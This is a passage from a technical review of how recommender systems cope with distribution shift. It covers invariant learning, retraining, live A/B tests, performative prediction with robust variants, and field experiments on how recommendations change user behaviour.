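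Zhu and colleagues give two practical reasons against invariant learning. Drift is continuous, so the log has no clear boundaries between environments, and the window could be an hour, a day or a month. Invariant methods also compare environments during training, so the system has to replay old data alongside new. Replaying takes a lot of resources with 28 billion training records, and it can make a model overfit to outdated patterns.

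They nevertheless tested IRM, V-REx and RVP, another method that penalises differences in risk between environments. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. KuaiRand is a public dataset of video views.

| Method | Shopee clicks | Shopee purchases | KuaiRand likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.8001 | 0.8895 | 0.9048 |
| IRM | 0.7803 | 0.8430 | 0.9036 |
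| V-REx | 0.7833 | 0.8452 | 0.9055 |
| RVP | 0.7832 | 0.8427 | 0.9012 |
| ELBO_TDS | 0.8036 | 0.8925 | 0.9102 |

All three invariant methods did clearly worse than ERM on Shopee's data and about as well as ERM on KuaiRand. None of the comparisons includes a DRO method. The results may also reflect how Zhu and colleagues set up the invariant methods. They list the settings they searched for their own method but not for the others, and they do not say how they divided the log into environments.

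The method, ELBO_TDS, makes altered copies of each record to imitate drift. It moves statistics up or down by up to two steps on a scale, hides some past purchases and drops some categories. One copy of Ana's record might raise the stove's recent sales and omit the tent from her history. Training makes the model's internal representations of the copies more similar. It also requires the model to reconstruct the original features, so that it preserves the differences between similar users.

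The altered copies resemble an ambiguity set, but training averages over them instead of optimising for the worst case. The "evidence lower bound" in the method's name bounds the likelihood of the altered data, so it does not bound the loss among future users.

In a two-week live test, ELBO_TDS raised the value of sales per user by 2.33% compared with a control group that used the same system with ordinary incremental training, which keeps updating a model on new data. When a major promotion began during the test, the control system's AUC fell sharply, while the AUC of ELBO_TDS was more stable and recovered faster. This is direct evidence of robustness to one sudden event. However, ELBO_TDS also improved average next-day accuracy in the offline tests, so the rise in sales may not have come mainly from its performance during the promotion.

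### Retraining as the standard remedy

Most operators respond to drift by updating the model. The Spotify study tested how much new data an update needs. Every six months, the researchers continued training on 20% of the new listening histories, selected by different methods. They measured how much each method closed the accuracy gap between no retraining and training on all the new data.

| Choice of new data | Gap closed after 1 year | Gap closed after 3 years |
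|---|---|---|
| Random | 38% | 42% |
| Selected by the model's internal representations | 55% | 61% |
| Selected by gradients | 72% | 78% |

The gradient method calculates how each history would change the model. It favours histories whose effect resembles that of 100 histories from the latest month, while avoiding near-duplicates. If training on all the new data restored the original accuracy, random selection would raise the three-year NDCG@50 from 0.69 to 0.82 of its initial value, and gradient selection to 0.93. Gradient selection takes about three times as much computation as selecting by representations. These are offline results on Spotify's logs, so they do not show how listeners would respond.

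Other companies update more often. *HMAF* (2026) describes an advertising system at Meituan that retrains one of its networks every day. The new version replaces the old one only if its offline accuracy is within 5% of the old version's. This check can stop a faulty update, but it does not limit the next day's loss.

*An Incremental Update Framework for Online Recommenders with Data-Driven Prior* (2023) trained an advertising model incrementally on 120 days of logs while trying to preserve its more stable knowledge. In a seven-day live test on 5% of traffic, the click-through rate rose by 1.99%. At Shopee, Wang and colleagues refresh one part of their model daily and keep each task's parameters separate, so that updates do not erase what the model has learned for that task. In their live test, sales value per user rose by 1.75%. In their 90-day offline study, pretrained knowledge that was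 not updated lost its value.

Many generative recommenders represent each item by a short code. *Mitigating Collaborative Semantic ID Staleness in Generative Retrieval* (2026) reports that operators often retrain the model on new logs but leave the codes unchanged, so codes based on past purchases gradually go out of date. Suppose a shop gave an atlas a code similar to a novel's because readers bought both. If campers start to buy the atlas, its code still groups it with the novel. Changing every code would disrupt the model, which was trained on the old ones, so the paper proposes updating the codes in a way that lets training continue from the existing model. *Drift-Aware Continual Tokenization for Generative Recommendation* (2026) estimates which items have drifted and tries to keep the codes of the others stable.

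### A live test before a sales festival

Promotions are hard to handle by retraining because users' behaviour changes within hours. *COTTI* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Fliggy, Alibaba's travel platform. The system trains the model to represent a user's ordinary and promotional histories similarly, and gives less weight to promotional records far from the user's usual interests. Around a promotion's announced date, it also raises the predicted probability of a purchase, especially where the model's prediction is unstable.

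COTTI's weighting often works in the opposite direction to DRO's. A camper's sudden purchase of a novel probably has a high loss, so DRO would give it more weight, while COTTI gives it less. Two units of COTTI's standardised distance reduce a record's weight by a factor of about 20. In offline tests, this weighting raised the recall of purchased items by 0.34 percentage points in categories the user already knew and lowered it by 0.08 points in new ones.

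The live test ran from 1 to 10 December 2025 on 25% of traffic. Compared with the existing system, COTTI raised the conversion rate by 3.14% and revenue per thousand recommendations by 2.68%. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not report how they divided the traffic, whether they randomised users or visits, how many were in each group, or whether other policies changed at the same time. They give no confidence intervals and do not fully define the conversion rate, the treatment of refunds or the period within which a purchase counts. A reader therefore cannot tell how much of the gain could be due to chance or to differences between the groups.

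The test also ended two days before the Double 12 sale on 12 December. COTTI handled all traffic on the day of the sale, so there was no control group at the peak. Huang and colleagues state that their design provides no distributionally robust guarantee.

### Live tests of the three frameworks

Published live tests that isolate DRO, IRM or domain adaptation in a recommender are hard to find. The closest one for DRO comes from Meta. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Session-Level Dynamic Ad Load Optimization using Offline Robust Reinforcement Learning*, decide how many adverts to place in each session of a social media feed. Their model estimates the long-term value of showing more or fewer adverts, assuming the worst case within an ambiguity set of possible changes from one session to the next. For the set they chose, the worst case simply subtracts a penalty from each training target:

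$$r+\gamma V(s')-\gamma\delta\|w\|.$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $V(s')$ is the estimated value of the next session, $\gamma=0.8$ is the weight on later sessions, $\delta$ is the radius and $w$ contains the model's weights. Liu and colleagues set the radius to 0.0001 for all their data, including two simulated control tasks, so it does not measure how far users drift. If $w$ has length 10, the penalty is 0.0008, while the values can be as high as 5 when rewards are between 0 and 1.

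Offline, both versions were trained on one morning's data and tested on the same afternoon's. The robust version scored 0.729 and the non-robust version 0.696 on a measure of how well a model balances advertising value against lost engagement. The gap is evidence that the penalty helps, although a small penalty on weights can also reduce ordinary overfitting.

For its live test, Meta replaced the robust model with a decision tree that imitates it, because the tree is faster. The theory behind the robust model does not cover the tree. Over three weeks, the experimental group saw fewer adverts in sessions that the tree selected, and the control group saw fewer in random sessions. Advertising value fell by 0.002% in the experimental group and 0.25% in the control group, while time spent rose by 0.10% and 0.08% respectively. Liu and colleagues divide the rise in time spent by the fall in advertising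 value to get an efficiency of 50 for the experimental group and 0.32 for the control group. The figure of 50 is fragile because the 0.002% loss was not statistically significant, and a loss of 0.02% would have given an efficiency of 5. The test shows that the tree chose sessions better than chance, but showing that the ambiguity set helped would require a comparison with the non-robust model.

Other work on DRO has not been tested on live users. *Distributionally-robust Recommendations for Improving Worst-case User Experience* (Wen, Yi and colleagues, 2022) reports better results for the worst-served users on two large datasets. *Popularity-aware Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses what it calls an "offline A/B test" on industrial video data. For IRM, the closest evidence to a live test is Shopee's offline comparison.

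Domain adaptation has reached production, but for problems other than ranking in an unseen future domain. *Adaptive Domain Interest Network for Multi-domain Recommendation* (2022) reports overall improvements in three parts of Alibaba's display advertising over a two-week live test. All three already existed, so the test did not involve an unseen future domain. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Ads Ranking Models through Domain Adaptation* (Radwan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2024) uses domain adaptation at Meta to predict how well a new advertising model will perform. Its estimates were better than those from propensity weighting, but the adapted model evaluates rankings rather than producing them.

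### What a live test can establish

A live test, or A/B test, randomly assigns users to two systems over the same period. Both groups experience the same season and promotions, so the difference in their results estimates the new system's effect under those conditions. That estimate is better evidence of usefulness than an offline score. In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026), one training method improved some offline measures but produced no significant change in the main live engagement measures.

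A short test covers only the conditions that occur while it runs. *X-split Argus* (2026), which describes a large advertising model, reports a seven-day test and then a reverse test a month after launch, in which some users were switched back to the old system. The reverse test confirmed the gains.

Testing on a small share of users can also give the wrong estimate for a full launch, because the old system still shapes most of the data. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, define this error as

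$$\mathrm{Bias}(\rho)=\tau_{\text{exp}}(\rho)-\tau^*,$$

where $\tau_{\text{exp}}(\rho)$ is the effect measured when a share $\rho$ of users has the new system and $\tau^*$ is the effect when everyone has it. At the gaming platform Roblox, a new thumbnail design had no significant effect in tests before launch, but later analyses found a positive one. Zheng and Zhao suggest including a stage in which half of the users have each system and checking whether the effect grows. They give no figures for the size of the bias.

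A higher conversion rate is evidence that a product improved, not that a bound held. Suppose a robust model's loss is guaranteed to be at most 0.32. If its loss in use is 0.40 and the ordinary model's is 0.45, the live test favours the robust model even though the guarantee failed. If the losses are 0.30 and 0.28 respectively, the guarantee held but the ordinary model is better. To test a bound, a company would have to calculate it before launch and then measure the same loss in use. None of the live tests described here does this. Most report sales, clicks or time spent, which the theorems do not bound.

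A better test of robustness would also create a known shift. *Improve ROI with Causal Learning and Conformal Prediction* (2024) does this on a short-video platform. In one setting, the models train on workday data and then run during a holiday or marketing campaign. The platform randomly assigns viewers to the original method, a modified version or random allocation, with the same budget for each. The same design could test DRO by comparing a robust model with an otherwise identical one whose radius is zero.

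### Comparing the assumptions with the measurements

A company can measure past drift, but setting the radius in DRO requires an upper limit on future drift. A fall in accuracy gives only a lower limit on drift. If Spotify's initial HR@50 had been 20%, the relative fall of 37% over three years would be 7.4 percentage points, so the total variation distance would be at least 0.074 and could be much larger.

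A JSD value does not determine a KL radius either. Suppose 2% of tomorrow's purchases involve new items and the rest follow the old distribution. The JSD is only 0.007, but the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is infinite. Companies that monitor drift often use the population stability index, a symmetric version of KL, and interpret it with rules of thumb. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) replaces these rules with thresholds based on sampling error. Such thresholds help detect that a distribution has changed, but they don't predict how far it will move.

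**Shared support.** New items arrive all the time, and even old items are missing from most users' records. Shopee's smaller dataset has 6.1 million users, 56 million items and 0.7 billion training records, so the log covers at most one user-item pair in about 490,000. Describing items by category and price can restore some overlap, because a new item may resemble old ones. Meta's advertising problem is much easier in this respect because it has only two choices per session. Liu and colleagues collected some of their data by choosing between the two at random, which a shop cannot do with millions of items.

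**Labelled environments.** Dates can be used to label some environments. Fliggy's data cover ordinary periods and three named sales festivals, which gives far fewer environments than the dozens that the IRM theorems can require. A company could create more by treating each day as an environment, but successive days may be too similar to reveal which relations are unstable.

**Unlabelled target data before deployment.** Zhu and colleagues point out that a recommender has no data from the future period it must predict. Once that period begins, inputs arrive immediately and clicks often follow within minutes, so the data are unlabelled only briefly. Purchases can take longer. Domain adaptation therefore suits a new branch with known customers better than next week's demand at an existing shop.

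The assumption that the relation between inputs and choices is stable fails within a single day in Meta's data. Liu and colleagues grouped sessions by trigger, such as opening the app or refreshing the feed, and found that the average time spent differed between morning and afternoon in every group. Promotions have a similar effect, because a discount can make a customer buy an item they would normally reject.

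The Spotify researchers divided each user's history into segments of 100 events and treated each segment as a separate training example. Segments from the same person are likely to be similar, so they can't be counted as independent samples. Suppose 10,000 users contribute 100 segments each and the losses on one user's segments have a correlation of 0.1. For estimating an average loss, the million segments give only about as much precision as 92,000 independent ones. A promotion that affects many users at once reduces the effective number further. Huang and colleagues likewise note that the large number of displays in their live test does not guarantee a precise result.

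### When retraining keeps the radius small

Frequent retraining can make a small radius realistic if behaviour changes gradually. If the total variation distance between consecutive days never exceeds 0.01, a model trained on yesterday's data faces a distance of at most 0.01 today. For a model trained equally on the last 40 days, the limit rises to 0.205, because the older days may be much further from today. Daily retraining is therefore not enough if most of the training data are old.

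Using only recent data makes the finite-data term larger. With 10,000 independent records a day, 1,000 candidate models and 95% confidence, that term is 0.023 for one day of data. Adding the shift brings the total to 0.033. The total is 0.031 for two days of data and 0.033 for three, so the best window in this example is two days.

The Spotify results suggest that weekly updates could keep the loss from gradual drift small, since accuracy fell by only 3% in the first week. A small radius is easiest to justify for clicks or plays on established items, because outcomes arrive quickly and the items are already in the log.

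Fast retraining helps much less at the start of a promotion. Shopee's control system was already training incrementally, and its accuracy still fell sharply. When a promotion is announced in advance, the operator knows when the change will come but has to estimate its size from earlier promotions, which may have been different. Fast retraining is also difficult when purchases take days to complete. If 20% of purchases happen more than a day after the recommendation, yesterday's log is missing them, and a model that treats them as refusals wrongly learns that demand has fallen.

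Retraining cannot help with a new item until the log contains responses to it. Launching a new model can also cause a sudden shift, because yesterday's log reflects what the old model displayed.

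## Shift caused by the recommender itself

Performative shift, unlike seasonal shift, depends on the model, so an operator partly determines the future distribution by choosing what to deploy. DRO with a fixed ambiguity set does not account for this, because the designer builds the set around the existing log before training the model. The guarantee holds only if the set contains the distribution that the trained model will produce, and training does not check this. If the example shop's new model is the first to display kettles, the next log will lie outside every KL set around the old one. Data from several past environments may not help IRM either, because earlier recommenders shaped all of them.

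### The distribution map

Theorists describe this feedback with a distribution map, which Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Performative Prediction*. Write $\theta$ for a model's parameters and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution that results from deploying it. The performative risk is the model's expected loss on the data it produces:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

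A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for its own data, so that retraining returns the same parameters:

$$\theta_{\text{PO}}\in\arg\min_\theta\mathrm{PR}(\theta),\qquad \theta_{\text{PS}}\in\arg\min_\theta\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{PS}})}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

Stability is easier to check than optimality. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, stability concerns one model and the data that model produces, whereas optimality depends on the data every other model would have produced.

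Suppose the shop's model is a single number $\theta$, its estimate of how much customers like camping gear. The higher the estimate, the more camping gear the shop displays and the more customers come to like it. Their preferences have a normal distribution with mean $1+\theta/2$ and variance 1. The loss is half the squared difference between a preference and $\theta$, so the $\theta$ that best fits any log is the mean of the preferences in it. The shop starts with $\theta=0$ and retrains after each round.

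| Deployed model | Mean preference it produces | Distance from the first log | Distance from the previous log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1.75 | 1.875 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Limit: 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first retrained model shifts the whole distribution by 0.5, so the resulting distribution lies outside a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.3 around the first log.

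The bound may still hold by chance. If we measure distance by root-mean-square movement, which suits a squared loss, the worst-case loss in the ball is 0.845, above the true loss of 0.625. But if the mean preference were $1+0.9\theta$, the true loss would be 0.905, above the bound. A larger radius would cover the shift without improving the model. The ball extends equally in both directions, so robust training returns $\theta=1$ at every radius, as ordinary training does.

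### When retraining converges

The result for repeated retraining uses three constants. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the distribution moves when the model changes:

$$W\big(\mathcal{D}(\theta),\mathcal{D}(\theta')\big)\le\varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

The constant $\beta$ limits how fast the loss gradient changes as the parameters or the data change, and $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss in the parameters. If $G(\theta)$ is the model that retraining produces after the deployment of $\theta$, Perdomo and colleagues prove that

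$$\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\|\le\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

If $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$, each round brings the model closer to a single stable point. In the example, $\beta=\gamma=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, so the distance to 2 halves each round. If the mean preference were $1+1.2\theta$, the model would grow without limit, starting with 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64. If it were $1-\theta$, as when customers tire of whatever the shop promotes, the model would alternate between 0 and 1.

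The theorem requires the loss to have positive curvature everywhere. Perdomo and colleagues give an example without this property in which retraining never converges, however small the sensitivity. Neural network losses generally lack it, so the theorem does not guarantee that retraining a modern recommender will converge, though it may well do so.

The theorem for finite logs requires $\varepsilon<\gamma/(2\beta)$, and halving the permitted error multiplies the number of records it requires per round by $2^m$, where $m$ is the number of values in each record.

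The distribution map also depends only on the current model, so deploying the same model must always produce the same distribution. This assumption fails if customers keep habits formed under an earlier recommender. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) raises the separate objection that the map hides how predictions become recommendations. Two shops with identical predicted scores could produce different logs if one always displays the top item and the other picks at random from the top ten.

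### Stable models and optimal models

In the camping example, the stable model is also optimal. The two differ in a coin-tossing example by Perdomo and colleagues, which can be adapted to the shop. Half the customers are campers and half are readers. The model predicts that a camper's next purchase will be camping gear with probability $0.5+\theta$, while the true probability is $0.5+0.2+0.2\theta$. For a reader, the predicted probability is $0.5-\theta$ and the true probability is $0.5-0.2-0.2\theta$. The loss is the squared error.

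| Model | $\theta$ | Predicted for campers | True for campers | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the log from $\theta=0$ | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model overstates campers' interest in camping gear. Its predictions strengthen customers' preferences, which makes those preferences easier to predict and gives the model the lowest loss. A model can therefore have low performative risk because it makes people more predictable, even if it doesn't serve them well.

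Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie within $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ of each other, where $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that when $\varepsilon$ is between $\gamma/(2\beta)$ and $\gamma/\beta$, retraining can converge to the model with the highest performative risk. For instance, suppose the loss is $\theta^2/2-\theta z$ and $z$ has mean $0.75\theta$. Retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75 each round, so $\theta$ converges to 0, where the performative risk, $-0.25\theta^2$, is highest.

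### An ambiguity set around the map

To find an optimal model, the designer needs to know the distribution map, and any estimate of it will contain errors. Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, protect against these errors by putting the ambiguity set around the map. The designer supplies a nominal map $\mathcal{D}$, and the set contains every map $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}$ that stays within a KL radius $\rho$ of it for every model:

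$$\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{D})=\big\{\tilde{\mathcal{D}}:\ \mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde{\mathcal{D}}(\theta)\,\|\,\mathcal{D}(\theta)\big)\le\rho\ \text{ for all }\theta\big\}.$$

As with ordinary DRO, if the true map is in the set, any model's true performative risk is at most its worst-case risk over the set. But here the centre of the set moves with the model.

Suppose the shop assumes that the mean preference is $1+0.5\theta$ when it is really $1+0.7\theta$. At $\theta=2$, the KL divergence between the assumed and true distributions is 0.08, so a set of that radius contains the true distribution. The worst-case loss over the set is 0.84 and the true loss is 0.58, so the bound holds. At $\theta=3$, the divergence is 0.18, and a set of the same radius no longer contains the true distribution.

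Xue and Sun also bound how much worse the robust model can be than the true optimum. They require the set to cover the true distribution only at the robust model, but the bound also needs the nominal map to be roughly right about the best model. Suppose the nominal map gives error rates of 0.5 for model A and 0.4 for model B, but the true rates would be 0.1 and 0.4. With a small radius, robust training picks B, whose true error rate is 0.3 higher than A's, although the stated bound approaches zero as the radius does.

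Estimating the map is hard for a recommender. In one of the paper's examples, the data shift by a linear function of the model's parameters. Identifying that function for a model with 64 parameters takes 65 suitably different deployments, and a modern recommender has far more parameters. More data from models already deployed cannot replace the missing deployments. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) proves for a related setting that if the designer knows the map's parameters only to within certain intervals, some error can remain no matter how many training records there are.

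Xue and Sun's experiments used credit records with simulated borrower responses, and synthetic data on a majority and a minority group. The robust model had a better worst case when the nominal map was moderately or badly wrong, but the ordinary performative optimum was better when the map was right.

### Robust retraining

Other methods retrain repeatedly instead of modelling the whole map, each time using an ambiguity set around data from the model in use. *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a method of this kind converges to a robust stable point, a model that robust retraining leaves unchanged. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2026) extends the approach to Wasserstein sets whose size can depend on the model, and to training by gradient steps.

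Their method fixes the penalty $\lambda$ in the Wasserstein dual instead of a radius, so a larger penalty means a smaller set. In each round, the algorithm moves the records to their worst-case positions for the current model, penalising the squared distance moved, and retrains on them. For the camping example with $\lambda=5$, the successive models are 0, 1.11, 1.60 and 1.82, again tending to 2. The early values are slightly higher than with ordinary retraining because the algorithm moves the records away from the current model.

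The convergence theorem requires bounded data, limits on the sensitivity and curvature, and a sufficiently large penalty $\lambda$. In the example, $\lambda$ must exceed 2 if we cut off the extreme tails of the distribution. A second theorem bounds the distance between the robust stable point and the robust optimum. The actual distance in the example is zero, but if preferences and models can range over an interval of width 10, the bound is about 222. This is vacuous because two models in that interval can't be more than 10 apart.

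Centring the set on each new log helps after the first round. The first retrained model moves the distribution by 0.5, beyond a radius of 0.3, but the next one moves it by only 0.25. Near the stable point the model barely changes, so almost the whole radius is left for shifts with other causes. But the convergence theorem does not show that the chosen radius covers the next step, so an operator would still need a limit on the sensitivity.

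Wang and colleagues tested their method on the same kind of credit data, with applicants who adjust some of their financial details in response to the model. Ordinary training was more accurate when applicants did not respond, and the Wasserstein and KL versions of the method were both more accurate when they did. Jia and colleagues also used a test in which people adapt to a classifier.

None of these three papers tests its method on a recommender. *Performative Debias with Fair-exposure Optimization Driven by Strategic Agents in Recommender Systems* (2024) applies performative prediction to recommenders where content creators respond strategically, but it does not use a robust set around the map.

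### How much recommenders change behaviour

Field experiments show that recommenders affect what people do, but the size of the effect depends heavily on what the recommender is compared with. In early 2025, Netflix measured the effect of routine improvements on 8.6 million subscribers over 60 days. One group had the continually updated recommender, and the other kept the version from before the test. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), who all worked at Netflix, report that the updates raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of different titles watched by 1.2%. The updates also made recommendations 5.7% less concentrated on a few titles, as measured by the sum of squared title shares, but viewing became only 1.2% less concentrated.

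Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, fitted a model of viewing choices to data from two million Netflix users. They estimate that engagement would fall by 4% if Netflix replaced its recommender with matrix factorisation, by 12% with recommendations based on popularity alone, and by 16% with random ones. These figures are simulated from the fitted model, so they depend on its assumptions.

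A small intervention can also have a lasting effect if the recommender learns from it. In 2022 a Chinese short-video platform ran a week-long campaign to discourage late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it raised the ranking of short videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep, until each user in the treatment group had received one. In a sample of 200,000 users, Luo, Yao and Zhang (*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, 2026) found that late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and that the increase in use lasted for weeks after the campaign.

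Luo and colleagues attribute this persistence to the new log. The old recommender had shown some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it, and their responses to the campaign led it to show them more. On this account, the recommender's estimate of users' tastes changed, not the tastes themselves. Persistence alone cannot rule out a change in taste, so Luo and colleagues also rely on which kinds of video users received afterwards and which users responded most.

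An experiment on the social media platform X found lasting changes in users' own choices. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among users who had previously had the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm shifted an index of political opinions by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Of those who switched, 11.7% followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. This difference was estimated from only 556 users and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.5 to 7.0 percentage points. The algorithm had no significant effect on party allegiance or on hostility between parties.

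Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that users kept following accounts they had discovered through the algorithm, which helps to explain the difference. A chronological feed therefore produces different data depending on which feed the user had before, which is evidence against a distribution map without memory. An earlier large experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no detectable effect on political attitudes from replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, but such a test can miss effects that persist after the algorithm is gone.

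### Why the effect is hard to identify

A recommender shows people what they already tend to like, so comparing people who did and did not receive a recommendation exaggerates the recommendation's effect. Zielnicki and colleagues compared the probability that a targeted user watches a recommended title with the probability that an average user watches it without a recommendation. They attribute 51.3% of the difference to existing preferences, 41.9% to the extra effect of recommendations on targeted users and 6.8% to the effect a recommendation has on anyone. This split assumes that the remaining variation in recommendations is as good as random once the model accounts for what the recommender knew. As a check, they compared the model's predictions of how viewers switch between titles with the results of a randomised experiment and found a correlation of 0.86.

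A change in the log does not prove that users' tastes have changed either. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) notes that bias can appear in a recommender even if preferences are static. If the shop stops showing Ana novels, her purchases will shift towards camping gear though her tastes stay the same. The cause may not matter for a performative guarantee, since the distribution has moved either way, but it matters a great deal for predicting what would happen if the shop showed novels again.

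None of these experiments measures the sensitivity $\varepsilon$ in the theorems. Comparing two models can give only a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, but the theorems require an upper bound that holds for every pair of models. Netflix's updates also changed the design of some models, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between the parameters of two different designs.

Evidence about creators is weaker still. Aridor and colleagues cite work showing that medium-budget films have remained viable in the streaming era, but streaming changed financing and distribution as well as recommendations. Experiments that randomise viewers miss the effect on creators because both groups choose from the same catalogue. If film-makers respond to a new recommender, their films reach the control group too.
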